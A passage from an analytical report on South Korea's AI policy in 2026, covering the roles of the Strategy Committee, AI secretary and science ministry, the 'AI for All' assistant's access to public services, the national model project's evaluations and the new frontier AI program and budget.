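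The ministry can arrange most of this with the companies alone, except where public services are involved. SK Telecom wants to link its assistant to Government24, the state's online service portal, so that people can get documents such as resident registration certificates. The Interior Ministry and other agencies have to agree to that because they control the administrative systems and the records in them. They would also have to agree to other services that would let an assistant apply for something on a citizen's behalf.

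In a survey of 1,000 adults aged 20 to 59 for Financial News, 38.6% wanted help finding and applying for government support and public services, second only to searching for information and getting answers, at 68.5%. Without the public-service functions, "AI for All" would compete mainly with chatbots that many people already have.

At the October meeting of the AI secretary's council, the science ministry asked other agencies to help connect the public data interfaces that were already open and to open more. It also wanted help with rules on how AI agents handle personal information, and with security testing. The companies began a closed trial the same month.

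Six weeks later, an industry source told 이 of Financial News that the government still had no common standard for how much access a private AI service should have to public data and administrative systems. Public agencies said they could not open administrative records and personal information to private companies wholesale. Existing laws limit the use of such data according to its type and purpose, and Song Kyung-hee, who heads the privacy commission, has said that a user's one-time consent is not enough for AI agents. She wants organizations to keep checking that an agent uses its authority properly, and to be able to prove that it does.

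It was also unclear whether the company or the agency would be at fault if an assistant filed the wrong application, and where the citizen could complain. The government said it would use the trial's results to settle data access before the public launch in December. That left very little time, and the science ministry cannot decide these questions by itself.

Opening more data may not be enough either. 이 (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, argued in *AI 3강 달성...새 AI 컨트롤타워가 해야 할 일* that the public data portal is still built for people who type in keywords and download files. He proposed one standard gateway through which AI agents could reach all public data, and suggested measuring success by the tasks the agents complete. This design seems right to me, but a single gateway would also make any mistake in access control much more serious.

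### Who carries out policy, and who is the control tower

Press accounts say the science ministry carries out AI policy, but Ha also calls the Strategy Committee an "executing" body. In August he said the committee would lead tasks that need several ministries and large projects that a single ministry would struggle to run. Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026) reports that he repeated the point the next day.

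The committee leads only nine of the Action Plan's 326 tasks, so Ha probably means that it will make sure other bodies carry out theirs. The tools he chose support this reading, since a committee that ran its own programs would have less need to influence other bodies' evaluations and budgets. Even so, the word could cause trouble if the committee's staff start to manage projects that ministry officials consider theirs.

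장 raised this problem when the new appointments were announced. If the boundaries are unclear, several offices may review the same project and each decision may take more steps. The risk is greatest if the committee gets involved in project details or the president's office intervenes in daily execution. The problem with "AI for All" is slightly different. Its rules on data access were still missing in November, even though the science ministry funds it, Ha made it one of the committee's three main aims, and Lee's council had it on the agenda.

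Korean officials and journalists like to call the body in charge of a policy its "control tower", and they have used the phrase for all three offices:

- **The Strategy Committee.** In his inaugural speech on August 31, 2026, Ha called it the country's highest control tower for AI policy, as 안 reported. The science ministry had described the committee in similar terms in 2025 and called itself the ministry dedicated to AI.
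- **The AI secretary.** Lee wrote on Facebook on August 30 that she would act as a control tower, turning the national AI strategy into industrial innovation and better public services.
- **The science ministry.** In May, Digital Today saw the control tower's center of gravity moving toward Bae, who was then also running the committee.

The committee has the strongest formal claim to lead AI policy, because its founding decree gives it the job of coordinating policy and checking progress. Lee's claim rests more on her access to the president. Bae's claim was strongest while the other posts were vacant, and the Gachon professor Yi (이) treated his double role as a stopgap. Bae still has the largest share of the tasks and the money for them.

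### Kim Kyung-man's transfer

On September 21, 2026, the science ministry sent Kim Kyung-man, the first head of its AI Policy Office, to run the Strategy Committee's support unit. Kim had managed the national model project and "AI for All" and explained the plan for distributing GPU support. He now helps Ha coordinate projects across ministries, according to ZDNet Korea.

Eom Yeol took over the AI Policy Office. He had been the director-general who handled AI policy cooperation with other ministries, and had worked on AI industry policy, safety guidelines and computing infrastructure since 2022. Eom and Bae had met in May 2024 at a seminar at Seoul National University, where Eom was on the panel for the government. Bae, who still ran LG AI Research, called for consistent government policy and wanted the presidential AI committee of the time to coordinate it.

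The transfer gives the committee someone who knows how the ministry's largest AI projects work and whom to call when one of them runs into trouble. It should also help Ha judge the ministry's proposals. The drawback is that Kim, on secondment from the ministry, will help oversee ministry programs that he designed, so the committee's outside members will have to supply some of the skepticism about them.

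## How the arrangement held up in 2026

The division of labor came under strain twice in 2026. Two of the three top officials left in the spring to run for the Assembly, and in September the press reported that the government might drop its best-known AI project. The episodes are connected because Bae was the only one of the three in office when he worked out much of the expensive program that will run beside that project.

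### Two resignations

President Lee approved Ha's resignation as AI secretary on April 28. A day later the Democratic Party announced that Ha would run in a June 3 by-election in Busan, Digital Today reported. Lim Moon-young, the Strategy Committee's standing vice chair, left on May 6 to run in Gwangju. Lim won and Ha lost.

Ha left with the national model project and the national computing center unfinished, and a cloud industry official called his departure "an extremely bewildering decision". Others thought he wanted to get AI laws through the Assembly, or had found that a presidential aide had limited power. The second explanation would fit the complaint in his book that secretaries are "only assistants", but it is still a guess.

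On May 14 the committee announced that Bae would run it for the time being. He was already one of its part-time vice chairs, and he kept that title while taking on the standing vice chair's duties. Nobody replaced Ha in the president's office.

An industry official told Digital Today that Bae's role was now extremely important, but that he could not completely replace the AI secretary "within the government structure". This is probably because Bae heads one of the ministries the secretary has to coordinate. If the science ministry and the Interior Ministry disagree about data, for example, Bae is a party to the dispute and can't easily mediate it. He also had little time to spare, because his ministry covers telecommunications, the postal service and cybersecurity as well as research. Another official described his burden as "very heavy".

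### What went ahead and what stalled

The committee's routine work continued without Ha. Its steering committee kept meeting every two weeks, and at the first meeting under Bae it reviewed progress on the AI Action Plan, the ministries' proposed AI projects for 2027 and the draft framework for legislation, according to 이. Members also discussed how to grade ministries on AI in the government's yearly evaluation. Work therefore continued on both this evaluation and the budget reviews, the committee's two main means of influence.

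The science ministry's own projects did fairly well too. By early August, construction of the national computing center had begun and "AI for All" was under way (박, 2026, *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다*). But the same article reported difficulties with policy and overseas projects. For example, a meeting between the committee and Anthropic fell through after Lim left, according to a ZDNet Korea headline of May 8. The CAIO council did not meet during the vacancy.

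Ha, who had caused half of the leadership gap, said on August 31 that tasks needing quick action had not made enough progress during it. He called this the most disappointing part of the committee's record. The few known cases suggest that ministries went ahead with work they could do alone, but work that needed someone to represent the whole government slowed down.

### The August appointments

Finding successors took much longer than the press expected. On June 17, *[단독] AI 수석에 AWS 이기혁 내정…李정부 'AI G3' 새 판 짠다* (장, 2026) reported that the president's office had all but chosen Lee Ki-hyuk, who ran startup programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), as AI secretary. It named Ha as the favorite for minister of small business and Park Tae-woong, a subcommittee head, as the favorite for the vice chair's post. None of these appointments happened. Two days later ZDNet Korea correctly reported that Ha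 would go to the committee instead, but this wasn't announced for another ten weeks.

By August 6 the secretary's post had been empty for 100 days, and people in the industry had stopped hearing even rumors about candidates. Some critics had already objected to bringing Ha back, calling it a revolving-door appointment.

Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, finally announced both appointments on August 30. He said that Lee Hae-min, whom the president chose from another party, could connect national strategy with changes in industry and public services, and that merit had been the only criterion. He also said Ha had helped launch the committee and knew its work well, according to Financial News' *Lee Jae Myung to Replace Ministers in Economy and Security Sectors* (2026).

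The appointments relieved Bae of his second job and gave the president an AI adviser again. Ha's new post also carries ministerial rank, which should help him in dealing with ministers. But he and Lee arrived just as the government was settling its 2027 budget, too late to have much say in the budget's biggest AI item.

### How the national model project worked

The science ministry launched the national model project in June 2025, shortly before Bae became minister. Koreans call it Dokpamo (독파모), an abbreviation of its Korean name. Its target was a Korean model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

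The ministry supplied the competing teams with GPUs and eliminated some teams after each evaluation so that the remaining ones could have more. Five teams started. Naver was out before the second round, and Motif Technologies, a small research-oriented company, joined late through an extra selection. The four teams in the second round were Motif, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. The ministry scored that round out of 100.

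| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

On August 18 the ministry eliminated Motif. The decision caused an argument because Motif had just come first in an international index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 47 points. Upstage had 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, 이 reported. LG had led the benchmarks in the first round.

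The scoring weights make the result less surprising. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so on a simple conversion Motif's 16-point lead over LG would have been worth four points. The users' scores alone could have offset that.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that Motif's model was weaker on usability but that no single category had decided the outcome. He would not publish each team's scores because he thought small differences might unfairly harm a company, so outsiders cannot check the result. He also addressed suspicions of "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to known tests. Artificial Analysis had looked into it and found no evidence of systematic memorization, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

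Motif objected to its elimination. For the third evaluation, Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wanted the ministry to announce specific usability targets in advance, so that losing companies could accept the result. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed measuring response times, running costs and how well a model works with other software (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). These would be clear improvements, because companies could prepare for them and outsiders could repeat the measurements.

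### From one project to two

The ministry was already rethinking the project by then. On July 20 Bae had called for a "two-track" strategy that would run a frontier AI program alongside the national models, and put its cost at 3.5 trillion won, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요* (2026). When the ministry announced the second-round result, it said it was discussing with other ministries a new kind of support for top-level models.

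At his first press conference on August 31, Ha said the government should review whether the project's format was still valid and how to narrow the gap with frontier models. He was answering a question about Motif, but said the issue was larger than any one company. He also thought the government should see what the three remaining teams achieved before designing a follow-up, 이 reported.

Funding moved faster, and the next day the Cabinet approved a budget bill with 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. The ministry's total AI budget was 9.42 trillion won, up 84% in a year, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. A week later the government's contribution to the frontier program was known to be about 4.7 trillion won. It would come as equity through a new Future Response Fund,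 giving the state a share of what it paid for, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026).

In late September, newspapers reported that the ministry might cancel the third evaluation and set up a special company to build a frontier model. The ministry said it had not decided to end the project or create a company.

Bae answered the reports in a Facebook post overnight on September 29–30. He wrote that the national model project would continue and that Korea should try to build frontier AI at the same time. He noted that a Stanford index counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, the third-highest national total and more than the five or six he had once hoped for. But he said many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the next aim should be AI that people choose to use at work. He was quoted as saying that it was time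 to think less about which teams to eliminate and more about how to develop more teams.

On October 2, Ryu said the ministry would still choose two finalists and give each 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. The finalists could join the frontier program or concentrate on models for particular industries. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, the frontier money would go to the winners of a new competition, and private investors would also have to contribute. Ryu said the companies in the national project had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would take this kind of concentrated effort. He also admitted that the eliminations had stigmatized the losing companies.

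The national project has continued, as Bae said it would, but the press was right that it had changed in an important way. It now focuses mostly on models for industry and public services, and the attempt to match the world's best models has largely moved to the frontier program.

People still disagree about whether Korea needs both. Bae argues that many users care more about cost, speed and security than about having the most capable model. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, replied that companies and public agencies would probably prefer a Korean frontier model once it existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University worried about paying twice for the same data. Both spoke to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Bae's argument is stronger for now, since a hospital or factory often needs a small model that it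 can run on its own machines, but the ministry should address Choi's worry about data, which is easy to do. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was harsher, writing that American and Chinese AI had been advancing all along and that "What was lacking was our strategy."

### Who decided on the frontier program

Lawmakers spent much of October trying to find out who had decided to invest so much, and where. When Park Jeong-ha of the People Power Party asked at the Assembly's audit on October 6, Bae replied that he had proposed the program himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*. Some meetings had no finished minutes because the program was still at the "ideation" stage.

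Park asked again on October 23. By then he was describing a 16 trillion won program, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He feared the government would pressure companies to contribute. Bae said the president had not ordered the program and that he had not heard the president's reaction directly. Park also wanted a draft budget that the ministry had reportedly sent to the finance authorities on May 29. Bae said they opposed handing it over, but lawmakers could look at it.

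Bae said he had first considered giving the frontier program to the two finalists of the national model project. But that project provides about 1,000 GPUs per company, while the frontier program would provide at least 10,000, so he expected accusations of favoritism. The ministry therefore switched to an open competition and to equity instead of grants, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. He had still not decided whether to set up a special company.

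This is good evidence of how much the minister can start by himself. It also shows how the vacancies weakened scrutiny of his plans. From mid-May until the end of August there was no AI secretary to question the proposal on the president's behalf, and Bae was running the committee that was supposed to check ministries' AI projects for overlap. Budget officials and the Cabinet still had to approve the money, but so few people were in a position to object that better minutes would have been especially useful.

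### Were Ha and Bae rivals?

There is little evidence of a rivalry. Jang warned in August about overlapping offices but did not describe an actual quarrel. Ha questioned the project's format, but Bae's promise to continue it was a response to press reports that came almost a month later, not to Ha. Bae had himself criticized the project in August, saying its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards".

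The clearest documented difference is over timing. Ha wanted to see the three teams' results before designing a follow-up program, while Bae's ministry already had one in the budget. Even this may not be a real disagreement, because Ha left the planning to the ministry and may just have avoided announcing its program a day early.

In public, Ha and Bae mostly agreed on the substance, though they may disagree in private. Both still wanted Korea to be able to build its own frontier AI. Ha said the government had to consider technical excellence and the spread of AI through industry together, and a month later Bae assigned these two goals to the frontier program and the national model project.

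### LG, Naver and conflicts of interest

Both men's former employers entered the national model project. Naver's elimination makes it hard to argue that the competition favored Ha's old company. LG is a more awkward case because Bae used to run LG AI Research, which is now one of the last three teams in a competition run by his ministry. LG advanced in the second round despite scoring lowest of the four teams on the international index.

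None of this shows that Bae helped LG. The other parts of the score could easily have made up the difference, and outside experts and users supplied 60 of the 100 points. But the ministry won't release the teams' scores, so it can't fully settle whether he did.

The best-documented safeguards applied to the public panel, which was new in the second round. About 1,400 people applied, and the ministry drew 200 at random. It required them to sign statements about their employers and possible conflicts of interest, and excluded some as a result. 185 people took part. Officials also looked for block voting, such as giving one company full marks. The panel's scores were worth only 10 points, though, and Ryu said they had not affected who advanced.

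안's account of that briefing and 서's accounts of the October audits include no questions about Bae's past at LG or Ha's at Naver, and no mention of a rule that would keep either man out of decisions about his old company. Such a rule may well apply to them, and the ministry should explain it before it chooses the finalists.

The questions on record are more general. Park, without naming LG, asked whether a company with 16 trillion won in capital would give a particular group a monopoly. In June, Jang described criticism that people from Naver kept appearing in AI and digital policy posts. The president had just nominated Han Seong-sook, a former head of Naver, as prime minister, and Ha was under consideration for a ministry. The rumored choice of an AWS executive also raised the worry that someone from a foreign cloud company would coordinate a policy of technological independence.

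The open competition partly answers the charge of favoritism, because companies outside the current finalists can also apply (Jie, 2026, *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*). Those would include Motif and Naver. But the competition also gives Ha a potential conflict of interest, because the committee he runs expects to discuss the program.

### Where the projects stood in December

The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2, 181 to 34, with 36 abstentions. The parties agreed to create the Future Response Fund but cut its planned spending by 6.4 trillion won, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). The frontier program's 4.7 trillion won was to come from this fund.

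Most of that money probably survived. After the vote, the ministry's AI spending for 2027 was still 9.4 trillion won, about the same as in the September bill (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*). The frontier program accounts for half of the total, so a large cut should have shown up in that figure. A smaller cut could have been offset by increases for other AI programs.

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were still in the national model project. The ministry once planned to finish the third evaluation by the end of 2026, but now expects to name the two finalists in February 2027. It could also choose the frontier program's lead developer as early as that month, for a start in March, according to a Reuters report carried by 凤凰网 in *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026). The three teams may therefore have to apply for frontier money before they know whether they are finalists.

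Companies and academics were also asking who would use the models. They told Kim that since the government was spending so much to develop Korean AI, it should become an early customer.
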